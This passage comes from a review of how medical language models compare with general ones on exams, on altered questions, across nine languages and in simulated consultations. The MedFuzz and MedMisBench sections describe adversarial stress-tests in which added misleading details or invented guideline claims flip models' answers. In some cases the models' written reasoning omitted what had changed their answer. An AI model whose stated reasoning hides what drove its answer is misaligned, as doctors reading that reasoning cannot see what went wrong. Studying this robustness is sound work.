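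Clinical Camel and the first version of Med42 were exceptions. With no solved examples, they beat their base model, Llama 2 70B, by 20 points or more on the sets about diseases in full notes. Their developers had trained them partly on conversations and on questions with answers. Llama 2 70B had no training in following instructions and often failed to give a suitable reply without examples. The researchers therefore warn that the gains may be overstated, because they may reflect training in how to answer a question more than any medical learning.

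The researchers then fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same training questions, training small added tables of numbers and leaving the original parameters fixed. On exam-type questions, the medical models now won 14 of 26 cases, tied 12 and lost none. Both MEDITRON models won on three of the four sets. The average gain was only 1.6 points, and the models built from the newer Llama 3 won less often than MEDITRON did. Fine-tuning brought no such advantage on hospital notes, where the medical models won 6.7 percent of cases, tied 90.7 percent and lost 2.7 percent. MEDITRON-70B tied on all eight sets of notes.

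Hernández Cano and colleagues were right that medical pretraining gives a better starting point for fine-tuning on exams, but the benefit was small and did not carry over to the kind of text doctors read and write every day.

### A German model with a control

Hospitals that run their own models are often limited to small ones, which tend to be weaker in languages other than English. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical training could close this gap in German, using models they called DeFineMed.

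German has no large public collection of medical papers comparable to PubMed, so researchers filtered the web. They had a language model label about 260,000 German web pages as medical or not, then trained a much smaller program on those labels and ran it over 428 million pages, of which it kept 7.3 million. They continued pretraining three general models on this text, going through it twice, for a total of 19 to 25 billion tokens per model.

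The models were tested on three medical subjects from a German version of MMLU and on 500 machine-translated MedQA questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Average, original | Average, after medical text | Average, after merging | German MedQA, original | German MedQA, after medical text | German MedQA, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 50.2 |
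| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 70.2 |

Models that were weaker to begin with gained more from continued pretraining, which raised the average by 6.6 points for Mistral 7B and by 1.6 for the 24-billion-parameter model. The standard error of each average is about 1.5 to 1.7 points, so the smaller gain could be chance.

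As a control, Doll and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text, of which less than 1 percent was medical. This raised the average from 59.1 to 61.7, so nearly half of the 5.8-point improvement came from general German text. On the MedQA questions, the model trained on random text scored slightly higher than the one trained on medical text, with 53.2 percent against 52.6. Most studies of medical pretraining have no such control, and without one a developer would have credited the whole gain to the medical filter.

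### How merging works and what it restored

Continued pretraining on web pages also causes models to lose the ability to follow instructions, an example of catastrophic forgetting. Doll and colleagues tried to repair this by merging each medical model with the original it came from, as Labrak and colleagues had done with BioMistral. The two models have the same structure, so every parameter in one has a counterpart in the other.

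The simplest way is to average each pair of numbers. Doll and colleagues used spherical interpolation (SLERP), which treats each list of numbers as an arrow and turns one arrow towards the other. If Ω is the angle between the two arrows and t is the share of the way to turn, from 0 (the original) to 1 (the medical model), the merged list is

sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω × original + sin(tΩ) / sin Ω × medical.

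For example, the plain average of the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 0.71. Spherical interpolation halfway gives (0.71, 0.71), which keeps the original length of 1. The aim is to blend the models without shrinking the values they use in their calculations. The researchers also varied t with depth. Roughly, from the first layer to the last, the parts that relate words to one another shifted from the original model to the medical one, while the other main parts shifted the opposite way.

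Merging added 3.4 points to Mistral 7B's score on the German MedQA, but it changed the two 7-billion-parameter models' average scores across all the tests by less than half a point. Merging was mainly meant to restore the models' ability to converse, which Doll and colleagues tested by having the merged models write free-form answers to medical questions. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, served as the LLM judge, picking the better answer from each pair. It preferred the merged Qwen2.5 to the original by 66 percent to 33. Against the much larger Mistral Small, the merged Qwen2.5 still lost most of the time, but its share of wins was 31 percent, up from 9 percent for the original.

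This comparison left out the unmerged medical models, so it can't show how much merging restored. The merged models also wrote longer answers, which may have helped them because the judge was instructed to reward completeness.

The merged Mistral 7B still mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 for the original, which would make it useless on a German ward whatever its exam score. However, both merged 7-billion-parameter models were less likely to invent facts or sound overconfident, according to another OpenAI model that checked the answers.

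For the 24-billion-parameter model, the judge preferred the original to the merged version. The model's score on German school mathematics problems fell from 65.0 to 53.8 percent after the medical training, and merging raised it only to 56.9 percent. This contradicts Doll and colleagues' claim that their medical models consistently beat the originals on non-medical tests. The model had lost some of a general skill and had little to gain from the medical text.

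### MedGemma and the Medmarks comparison

Google's MedGemma is probably the best-known family of open-weight medical models now. Google built it from the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, its general open-weight model, and described the work in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). The smaller model takes images as well as text, so Google trained its image-processing part on medical pictures such as X-rays and tissue slides, and its language part on medical text and images. The training went beyond predicting the next word of raw text to include distillation, which adjusts a model until its answers resemble those of a larger one, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

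Warner and colleagues tested three MedGemma models and three Chinese medical models in Medmarks, their comparison of 61 models. They ranked the models by mean win rate over the 19 tests that a program can mark. A model's win rate on a test is the share of the other models it beats, with a tie counting as half. They weighted each test by the logarithm of its number of questions, so MedQA, with 1,270 questions, counts only about one and a half times as much as a test with 100. The last two columns of the table give each model's computing time on these tests, in hours on one high-end graphics processor.

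| Medical model | General counterpart | Win rate, medical | Win rate, general | Hours, medical | Hours, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.378 | 0.321 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.502 | 0.461 | 40.3 | 6.3 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.552 | 0.517 | 69.2 | 17.4 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.552 | 0.500 | 47.1 | 5.7 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.598 | 0.603 | 241.2 | 403.0 |

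The medical model did better in four of the five pairs, and for the MedGemma models and AntAngelMed the advantage held on most of the individual tests. Warner and colleagues conclude that medical adaptation can be quite useful, but the differences are modest. The ranking included 71 models and settings, so the rise from 0.461 to 0.502 means that MedGemma 27B beat about three more rivals than Gemma 3 27B did on a typical test. For AntAngelMed, another table in the same paper gives 0.489 against 0.487, which would be almost no gain.

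Longer reasoning may also explain part of the advantage. The four medical models that did better than their counterparts used four to nine times as much computing time, while Baichuan-M3 used less than its counterpart and scored slightly lower. The times are rough because the researchers did not tune the software for every model, but gaps this large probably mean that the medical models wrote much longer reasoning before they answered. Longer reasoning raises scores by itself. When Warner and colleagues switched OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, a general model, from its low to its high reasoning setting, its win rate rose from 0.482 to 0.536, a bigger gain than MedGemma 27B had over Gemma 3.

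The paired models differ in more than medical training. The researchers point this out for Baichuan-M2, which was trained to reason at length while Qwen2.5 was not. The sampling settings also differed because the researchers followed each developer's recommendations. MedGemma 27B always took its most probable token, while Gemma 3 27B drew its tokens at random. It isn't clear how much this mattered.

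Baichuan-M3's advantage over its general counterpart was on Medmarks' open-ended tasks, where LLM judges mark free-text answers. Its win rate there was 0.568, against 0.516 for the general model. Medical training may help more with written answers to patients and doctors than with exam questions, although this comparison covers only one pair of models.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Jeong and colleagues found that medical models rarely beat their base models, while Warner and colleagues found that they usually do. The two comparisons have no medical models in common. Warner and colleagues left out older medical models, which would include MEDITRON, because they considered them badly outdated.

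The biggest difference is probably the kind of training. MEDITRON, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM learned from raw text, mostly papers that their base models may already have seen. MedGemma and the Baichuan models were also trained extensively to answer medical questions. The 2025 results from Jeong and colleagues support this explanation, because MEDITRON and the others outperformed general models on exam questions only after both had been fine-tuned. Training a model to answer questions may bring out knowledge that it already has but doesn't use reliably.

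Scores also depend on how answers are marked. Warner and colleagues noticed in early trials that medically tuned models were more likely than others to ignore instructions about answer format, and so lost marks for correct answers. They wrote a more forgiving marking program that accepts the letter, the full text of the option, or both. In the 2024 comparison, free-text answers in the wrong format often counted as mistakes, and the losses shrank when the model could only choose a letter.

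In the German experiment, medical models made from weaker general models gained the most. Medmarks fits this pattern, since the only pair without a gain on the automatically marked tests was the one with the strongest general model. The strength of the base model can't explain the whole disagreement, because Llama 2 was weaker than Gemma 3 and MEDITRON still gained little before fine-tuning. But the pattern suggests that the gains should shrink as general models improve.

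Finally, the two teams judged leads differently. Jeong and colleagues required a statistically significant lead on each question set, and more than half of their sets were small. Warner and colleagues ranked models by any lead, without margins of error, on a wider mix of tests that included medical calculations and long patient records. A medical model that scored one point better on every test would have tied on nearly every set in the first comparison and climbed several places in the second. The Medmarks team also used one prompt per test, usually the one published by the test's creators. This avoids tuning the prompt for the medical model alone, but it doesn't show the best score each model could reach.

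### Medical models and newer general ones

For someone choosing a model, its rank among all available models matters more than its lead over its own base model, and general models have the stronger record in such rankings. Jeong and colleagues point out that by early 2025, Meta's general Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters ranked above MEDITRON-70B on a public leaderboard of medical question sets, though it is about a ninth of the size and came out only five months later. In Medmarks, the general Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters had a win rate of 0.489, far above MedGemma 4B and almost level with MedGemma 27B.

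Google's own figures give a similar result. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists these scores, in percent:

| Model | Type | MedQA, four options | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Medical | 64.4 | 55.7 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Medical | 69.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3 VL 4B | General | 76.8 | 63.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 85.3 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 94.3 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 95.1 | 86.1 |

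Qwen3 VL 4B and MedGemma 1.5 4B are the same size, both handle images, and both can be downloaded, so a hospital could run either one on the same machine. On MedQA, Qwen3 VL 4B scored 7.7 percentage points higher, a difference of almost 100 questions. The Gemini models score far higher than both, but a hospital can't download them.

The table shows exam scores and doesn't cover reading medical images, which is largely what MedGemma was designed for. Still, developers of medical models have to start from an existing general model, and a better one has often come out by the time the medical version is ready. They can repeat the medical training on the newer model, as Google and others have done, but each repetition takes further work and improves the newer model less.

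## Exam questions with the answer choices changed or removed

Almost all the exam scores so far come from questions that list the possible answers, and most of those questions have been on the public web for years. Several groups have changed the form of such questions while keeping the medical content. They removed or replaced the right option, swapped a drug's name for a synonym, added misleading details, or translated the text. If a model's score comes from medical knowledge, these changes should lower it only slightly. They usually lower accuracy, sometimes by a lot, though part of the drop comes from the altered questions and not from the models.

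### The same questions without options

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on the same 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, first with the answer options listed and then with only the question, so that each model had to write its own answer. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model that was not one of the twelve, judged whether the written answers matched the official ones. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 percent with the options to 50.9 percent without them, and every model lost at least 23 percentage points.

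The table shows seven of the twelve models, with accuracy in percent. The last column gives the average number of tokens per question, calculated from the paper's totals and counting both the question and the model's reply.

| Model | With options | Without options | Drop in points | Tokens per question without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8 | 65.9 | 23.9 | 490 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6 | 60.7 | 28.9 | 1,950 |
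| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9 | 57.1 | 27.8 | 400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 390 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3 | 46.5 | 36.8 | 530 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1 | 48.5 | 37.6 | 180 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 210 |

Free text is harder to mark than a letter, so errors by the judge could have caused some of the drop. When the researchers checked the judge, it accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the right option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. An independent licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49. In the remaining case, the judge had accepted an answer that named DNA damage in general where the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA, and the veterinarian called it borderline.

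Some of the drop comes from losing lucky guesses. If a model guesses at random on every question it can't otherwise answer, a score of 82.3 percent means it answers about 76.4 percent without guessing, so guessing would explain about six of the 31 points. Options also help when a model has only part of the information it needs, since it can rule out implausible ones or pick out a correct answer it would not have produced. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures this ability to use the options.

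### Questions that need their options

That conclusion is probably right, but the experiment can't show how large the part is, because some exam questions have no single correct answer without their options. One MedMCQA question reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Many statements about a child's molar are true, and a model that wrote one of them would still be marked wrong unless it matched the answer key.

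Other questions can be answered without the options, but then have more than one correct answer. For the MedMCQA question about a gene-editing tool, zinc-finger nucleases would be just as correct as CRISPR. In the MedQA question about the man with ALS, a mutation in SOD1 is clearly the best of the listed options, but a good neurologist who couldn't see them might name the C9orf72 gene, a more common inherited cause of ALS in people of European descent. The judge compares each answer with the key, so it would probably reject C9orf72.

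The results partly fit this explanation. Scores dropped by an average of 35.6 points on MedMCQA, which has many short "which of the following" questions, and 28.7 points on MedQA, where the long case description narrows down the answer. But MedMCQA also tests more obscure facts, which are harder to produce from memory. Separating these two causes would require identifying the questions that depend on their options, or having doctors answer the whole set without options. Nananukul and Kejriwal did neither, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 50.9 percent.

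Bad questions affect all twelve models, so they are a poor explanation for the differences between them. Mistral Large 3 scored about one point below MedGemma 27B when given the answer options and almost nine points above it without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical data rely more on the options than general models do.

Shorter reasoning may also explain the drops. Without options, MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens per question, including the question, which leaves room for little more than the answer. Qwen 3.7 Plus used more than ten times as many. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the third-largest drop, went from about 5,700 tokens per question with options to 530 without. The three models that lost the most therefore seem to have written much less reasoning without options. Length doesn't fully explain the drops, since GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least with only 490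 tokens. Still, the effect of the MedGemma models' medical training is uncertain until someone reruns them with the same amount of reasoning in both versions. The pattern is also missing from MedBullets, where MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, the average for all twelve models.

### "None of the other answers"

A smaller change is to replace only the correct option. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) did this with 100 MedQA questions, using "None of the other answers" as the replacement. A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, writing out their reasoning each time.

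All six models scored lower on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6 to 83.8 percent and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6 to 79.4. Llama 3.3 70B fell the most, from 80.9 to 42.6 percent, and the other three lost between 26 and 37 points.

The altered questions are harder, so Bedi and colleagues are too strict in arguing that a model that reasons through the case should keep its score because the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions. Someone who has diagnosed ALS and half remembers its genetics will recognise SOD1 in a list, but if "None of the other answers" replaces it, they have to be sure that SMN1 is wrong. Exam questions often ask for the most likely cause or the best next step, and the wrong options may be partly right. The clinician's check removed the questions where this made the new answer doubtful, but no doctors took both versions, so nobody knows how many points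 a person would lose. With 68 questions, the results are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for o3-mini's loss runs from about 11 to 30 points.

Llama 3.3 70B's 38-point drop is hard to explain by difficulty alone, since DeepSeek-R1 lost only nine points on the same questions. When the familiar right answer was missing, Llama 3.3 70B often picked one that a clinician had judged to be wrong.

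Reordering the options is an even smaller change, since the right answer stays the same and only its letter differs. Warner and colleagues report in their Medmarks comparison that bias towards certain positions, which Medprompt counters by shuffling, mainly affects smaller models. The exception was xAI's Grok 4, which was among the most affected even though it ranked third of 71 models and settings on the automatically marked tests. Unlike the two changes above, reordering doesn't make a question harder for a person, so any drop in score is due entirely to the model.

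### Rebuilding a question from its options

Models may also do well because they saw the questions in training. To test for this contamination, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each model only the answer options and the kind of exam they came from, and told it to write the question. The judge then decided whether the result matched the original.

Qwen 3.7 Plus could rebuild 26.8 percent of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9 percent. The two MedGemma models could rebuild 17.9 and 15.5 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, at 9.3 percent. With the options restored, models correctly answered an average of 88.4 percent of the questions they could rebuild, compared with 81.0 percent of the others.

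A model can reconstruct a question it has never seen from the answer options alone. For example, a reader can infer from the options "HLA-DR2", "SOD1 mutation", "SMN1 mutation" and "viral infection" that the question is probably about the cause of a motor neuron disease. Such questions are also likely to be easier to answer, and stronger models should be better at both reconstructing and answering them.

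Several further checks favour inference over memory:

- Two raters, both copies of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, read 120 of the successful attempts. They agreed that 107 could be worked out from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This check is weak, because the instructions had asked for a bare question without invented patient details.
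- The researchers gave the models the first half of 180 questions and asked them to complete the text exactly. Naming the dataset should help a model that has memorised it, but the completions were no closer to the original (22.4 against 22.3 on a 100-point scale of overlap). Only 10 of 2,160 were nearly word for word.
- Some models rebuilt a question that others could not. Comparing models on the same question removes differences in difficulty, and the link with accuracy then disappeared. The odds of a right answer were only 1.07 times as high for models that had rebuilt the question, which is well within chance.

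The models were more accurate on questions they could rebuild than on the others, by 7.4 points with answer options and 14.5 points without. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe this as a doubling of the gap, but they also note that the doubling disappears when they compare odds, meaning right answers per wrong one. With options, the odds were 7.6 on the questions the models could rebuild and 4.3 on the others. Without options, they were 1.7 and 0.94, and the ratio is about 1.8 in both cases. The gap in points looks smaller with options mainly because the scores are closer to 100 percent.

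Most of the score doesn't come from questions that models could rebuild. Even the best models failed to rebuild about three quarters of the set, and average accuracy on the questions that models couldn't rebuild was only about a point below the overall figure. This doesn't rule out contamination, because a model may have seen a question often enough to favour the right option without being able to write the question out.

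### What the training data contain

For most models, nobody outside the company can search the training text, so Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, searched Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens of web pages, books and papers. They looked for runs of eight consecutive words or word pieces from the exam questions. They counted 99.2 percent of the MedQA test questions as contaminated, and 34.1 percent of the MedMCQA validation and test questions.

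Those figures show that MedQA is widespread on the web, but they may overstate how many complete questions are there. Exam cases are full of stock phrases, such as "comes to the physician because of", which is already six words long and appears in thousands of practice questions. If one shared run of words was enough to count as a match, a long case could match without its answer ever appearing. The much shorter MedMCQA questions give fewer chances for such a match.

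A model can also score poorly even when its training data includes the test questions. OLMo 1.7, a small open model trained only on Dolma, answered 31.2 percent of the MedQA questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Larger models can memorise more, so this result may not apply to them.

### Brand names for generic ones

In their main experiment, Gallifant and colleagues replaced generic drug names with brand names. Patients often call ibuprofen Advil, but exam questions nearly always use the generic name. The researchers built a list of matching pairs, made the swaps in 378 MedQA and 348 MedMCQA questions, and had two physicians remove questions where the swap caused an error. For example, a brand that exists only as a cream can't replace a drug given into a vein.

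Llama 3 70B fell from 76.6 to 69.7 percent, and Llama 3 8B fell from 60.0 to 53.9 percent. Yet the larger models were right more than 97 percent of the time when the researchers asked them directly which brand belonged to which generic drug. The models could match the names but didn't reliably use the match when answering another question.

The researchers suspect memorisation, but the results don't fit that explanation well. If models had memorised the questions, changing a word should lower scores most on MedQA, which overlapped most with web text. Instead, Llama 3 70B lost 11.5 points on MedMCQA and only 2.4 on MedQA. A simpler explanation is question length. In a short MedMCQA question, the drug's name may be the only clue, while a MedQA case still contains the patient's age, symptoms and test results.

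Two versions of Llama 3 8B that other developers had fine-tuned on biomedical questions scored 80 and 85 percent on the original questions, compared with 60 for the base model. After the swap, they lost 14 and 15 points, twice as much as the base model. They were still more accurate than the base model, so fine-tuning had taught them something, but part of the gain depended on the exact wording.

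The paper's scores for commercial models need more caution, because something probably went wrong in the scoring of at least some of them. It reports 96.3 percent for GPT-3.5 on the original MedQA questions, which is higher than GPT-4o's 90.4 percent, but Nori and colleagues had measured 53.6 percent for GPT-3.5 on the full test. GPT-4o lost only 2.9 points, falling to 87.4 percent, which would suggest that stronger models cope better if the scores were reliable.

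Drug names may matter partly because many generic names reveal the type of drug through their endings, such as "-olol" for beta blockers, while brand names usually don't. Metoprolol, for example, is sold as Lopressor. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes a study of Olmo 3, the institute's recent family of fully open models. For 51 to 59 percent of the drugs, the models showed little sign of knowledge about the particular drug. For another 12 to 18 percent, they seemed to infer the type from the name. A newer model of this kind can therefore still be confused by a brand name, but Olmo 3 is not among the strongest models, and the figures may not apply to those.

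### Misleading details

Exam writers leave out details that might mislead a candidate through prejudice, but a doctor's notes may contain many of them. In *MedFuzz*, Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024) used one model to add such details to MedQA questions and another to answer them. They gave the first model, GPT-4, the right answer and instructions not to change it. After each failed attempt, GPT-4 received the other model's reasoning and confidence in each option, then tried again, up to five times.

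In one question, a six-year-old boy has jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain, and his blood contains elongated, curved cells. The answer is sickle cell disease. GPT-4 added that the family was poor, relied on herbal remedies and often brought the boy to hospital with minor complaints. It also added that his parents came from a region where haemoglobin C, a different blood variant, is more common, and that a sibling had alpha-thalassaemia. The answering model changed its answer to haemoglobin C. Some of these details are irrelevant or appeal to stereotypes, but the region and the sibling's condition are weak evidence for other blood disorders, so the question became somewhat harder.

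Ness and colleagues tested seven models, including MEDITRON-70B, on 1,181 questions. Accuracy fell with each further attempt to mislead the models, by less each time. After five attempts, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were still comparable to the average human score on the USMLE, which the researchers put at 76.6 percent. In 10 to 20 percent of successful attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the model's written reasoning mentioned none of the added details that had apparently changed its answer, so a doctor reading it would not have seen what went wrong.

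Repeated attempts lower a score even when the added details have no effect, because the models' answers vary randomly from one attempt to the next. A model that is right nine times out of ten will be right five times in a row only 59 percent of the time. Ness and colleagues checked for this on a few individual questions by writing 30 harmless versions of the added text, with the same sentence structure, and testing whether those changed the answer as much as the original text did. In the sickle cell case, none of the 30 did. The other cases they examined did not clearly differ from chance.

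*MedFuzz* tested models that are now outdated. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the closest test of newer ones, added false medical claims instead of patient details. It tested seven models at various reasoning settings on 10,932 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA and two other sets. Each question included one invented sentence supporting a wrong option, for example a false threshold for treating melanoma, presented as if from a guideline. Average accuracy fell from 71.1 to 38.0 percent, and the models got wrong about half of the questions they had first answered correctly.

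Models abandoned 18.5 percent of their right answers when a patient appeared to be making the claim, and 69.5 percent when it came from an official-looking document. Deferring to the document isn't entirely unreasonable, because a model that can't look up the guideline has little reason to doubt it. When the researchers let Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web on one especially hard part of the test, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 81.5 to 16.1 percent. A warning in the prompt that the added text might be false lowered the rate by only 10 to 14 points.

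The added sentences sometimes damaged the questions too. A panel of clinicians, medical students and researchers reviewed a sample, and only 84 percent of the reviews confirmed that the official answer was still right. The panel also judged 89 replies from three strong models to questions containing a false claim. It found that 34 of the replies were wrong, incorporated the claim and could cause serious harm.

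### Nine languages

A well-translated question keeps the same medical content. For *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) machine-translated the same 1,000 items into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Two medical experts fluent in English and the other language then checked every translation. Fourteen models answered multiple-choice questions and questions about how two medical statements relate, both in English and in translation.

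On average, the models lost 2 to 4 points in German, Spanish and Portuguese, about 6 in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. The differences between models were just as large. *HealMed* found that average accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu was 1.9 to 5.5 points lower than in the other six languages for the five commercial models, and 13.6 to 20.8 points lower for the three medical models, which included MedGemma 27B. No open-weight model, medical or general, averaged more than 60 percent in those three lower-resource languages, while every commercial model averaged at least 79 percent.

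Translation errors probably explain only a small part of these losses. The researchers tested the models on both the original machine translations and the corrected ones. After an adjustment for chance differences in English, the corrections raised or lowered accuracy by about 4 points in Swahili and 6 in Zulu. These shifts are large enough to matter in a close comparison but much smaller than the losses. The experts rated the Swahili translations lowest but changed few words in them, so some errors may remain.

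In these results, the models that a clinic in a Zulu-speaking area could run itself had the largest drops. This matters because people hoped that MEDITRON and similar models would help places with few resources.

### Do stronger models lose less?

There is good evidence for the objection that the problem mostly affects weak or old models and will fade as models improve. Without options, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about a quarter of its right answers, while Llama 3.1 8B lost about half. The larger model from each developer led the smaller one by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without, although this widening also disappears when the researchers compare odds. In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, the two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost far less than the other four.

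But a high score on the ordinary test is not a reliable sign that a model is strong in this sense. One of those other four models started level with DeepSeek-R1, at 92.6 percent, but lost 34 points, while DeepSeek-R1 lost nine. In *HealMed*, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B had almost the same overall accuracy, about 65 percent, but the gap between the two groups of languages was 26.8 points for Qwen and 9.7 for Gemma.

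The test with false claims provides the clearest counterexample. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on the unaltered questions, 83.5 percent, but the false sentences overturned 65.0 percent of its right answers. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower on the unaltered questions, 81.3 percent, and lost 36.1 percent of its right answers. Gemini 3 Flash had written the false sentences, which might have made them more likely to mislead another Gemini model, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite a sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as badly on the rewritten sentences.

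More reasoning did not reliably protect the models from false claims either. It made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a little harder to mislead. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, used more reasoning, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 71.0 to 77.6 percent, but false claims overturned 54.0 percent of its right answers, up from 37.5 percent.

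## Simulated consultations and real hospital records

An exam question gives a model a finished summary of the patient, even when the answer options are removed or the drug names changed. Somebody has already asked about the symptoms, examined the patient, chosen the tests and left out most of what didn't matter. Two experiments published in *Nature Medicine* removed parts of that help. In one, the model had to ask questions to learn the patient's story. In the other, models including MEDITRON had to decide which examinations and tests to request for real hospital patients.

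### Turning exam cases into conversations

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, built a test called CRAFT-MD from 2,000 written cases. Of these, 1,800 are MedQA questions that ask for a diagnosis, and 100 are skin disease cases from an online question bank. Three dermatologists wrote the other 100 for the study, so the models could not have seen them in training.

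In the simulated consultations, one language model plays the patient. It is given the full case text and told to answer each question in one plain sentence, reveal only what the question asks for and invent nothing. The model under test plays the doctor, asking one short question at a time until it is confident of a diagnosis. GPT-4 then judges whether that diagnosis names the same disease as the official one. It accepts a broader name, such as lymphoma for Hodgkin's lymphoma, but rejects a narrower one, because the case might not justify the extra detail.

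One of the paper's examples describes a 55-year-old man in intensive care after bowel surgery, with sepsis, fevers and respiratory failure. Small blisters have suddenly appeared on his trunk and arms. He is wrapped tightly in blankets, and the blisters survive a light touch but break under firmer pressure. The official diagnosis is miliaria crystallina, a harmless rash caused by sweat trapped just under the skin, so the fevers and the blankets are important clues.

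The doctor model starts the conversation with none of this information. The patient model mentions a sudden rash with blisters on the chest and arms. The doctor model asks about age and sex, how long the rash has lasted, contact with anything new, and new medicines. The patient says he has just been in hospital. The fevers and blankets never come up in the exchanges that the paper prints, but the doctor model still names miliaria crystallina, the official answer.

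The researchers tested the November 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Each model answered every case as a written text and as a conversation, with and without four answer options. For the conversations with options, the researchers deleted the model's own diagnosis from the end before showing it the choices. The table gives accuracy in percent.

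| Model | Written case, options | Written case, no options | Conversation, options | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0 | 48.6 | 62.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7 | 37.5 | 46.7 | 16.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.7 | 22.2 | 42.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.5 | 16.9 | 31.9 | 6.6 |

### Why the conversations lowered the scores

On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 lost 19.3 points when a conversation replaced the written case. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite everything the patient had said as a single paragraph, much like an exam case, and gave that paragraph to the doctor model. GPT-4 recovered 4.2 of the lost points. Difficulty combining scattered facts therefore explains about a fifth of the loss, and most of the rest probably comes from facts that never came up in the conversation.

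Dermatologists checked 45 conversations from each model. GPT-4 had collected the full relevant history in 71 percent of its conversations, and Mistral 7B in 9 percent. In 47 percent of GPT-4's conversations, the model stopped asking questions before the patient had said enough for the dermatologists to settle on a single most likely diagnosis. GPT-4's questions still improved its accuracy. When given answer options, it scored 52.0 percent from the patient's opening complaint alone, 10.7 points less than after a full conversation. Mistral 7B scored slightly higher from the opening complaint alone than after a full conversation.

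However, the rules of the test made some of the missing facts hard to obtain. Some written cases include examination findings and laboratory results, but the instructions told the doctor model to ask about age, sex, symptoms, past illness, medicines and family history. A human doctor limited to those subjects would also lose points. The dermatologists in the study answered only the written cases, so there is no human score for the conversations. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the experiment with neurosurgery board questions and found the same kind of drop. Accuracy improved when the system also gave structured access to clinical data.

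On the written skin cases, one dermatologist got 86 percent right with answer options, and another got 87 percent right without them. This suggests that a specialist needs the options much less than the models did, a comparison missing from the exam sets in the previous section. But the two dermatologists were unsure about many of the public cases, which needed a photograph, and some of those cases had several reasonable diagnoses without the options.

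Memorised exam questions are unlikely to explain the gap between written cases and conversations, because the gap also appeared on the 100 new cases. A bigger concern for anyone who relies on exam scores is that the newer of two Mistral 7B versions scored 19.6 points higher than the version before it on written cases with answer options, but 1.5 points lower in conversations without them.

### The limits of a simulated patient

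The simulated patient in CRAFT-MD is easier to interview than most real patients because it answers the question asked, briefly and almost always in line with the case. When the doctor model asks about something the case doesn't mention, the patient model either replies that it has no information or denies the symptom, and such a denial can mislead the doctor model. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), a newer system of the same type, the simulated patient answers "I don't know" instead. This avoids misleading denials, but a real patient could usually answer a question such as whether they have had a fever.

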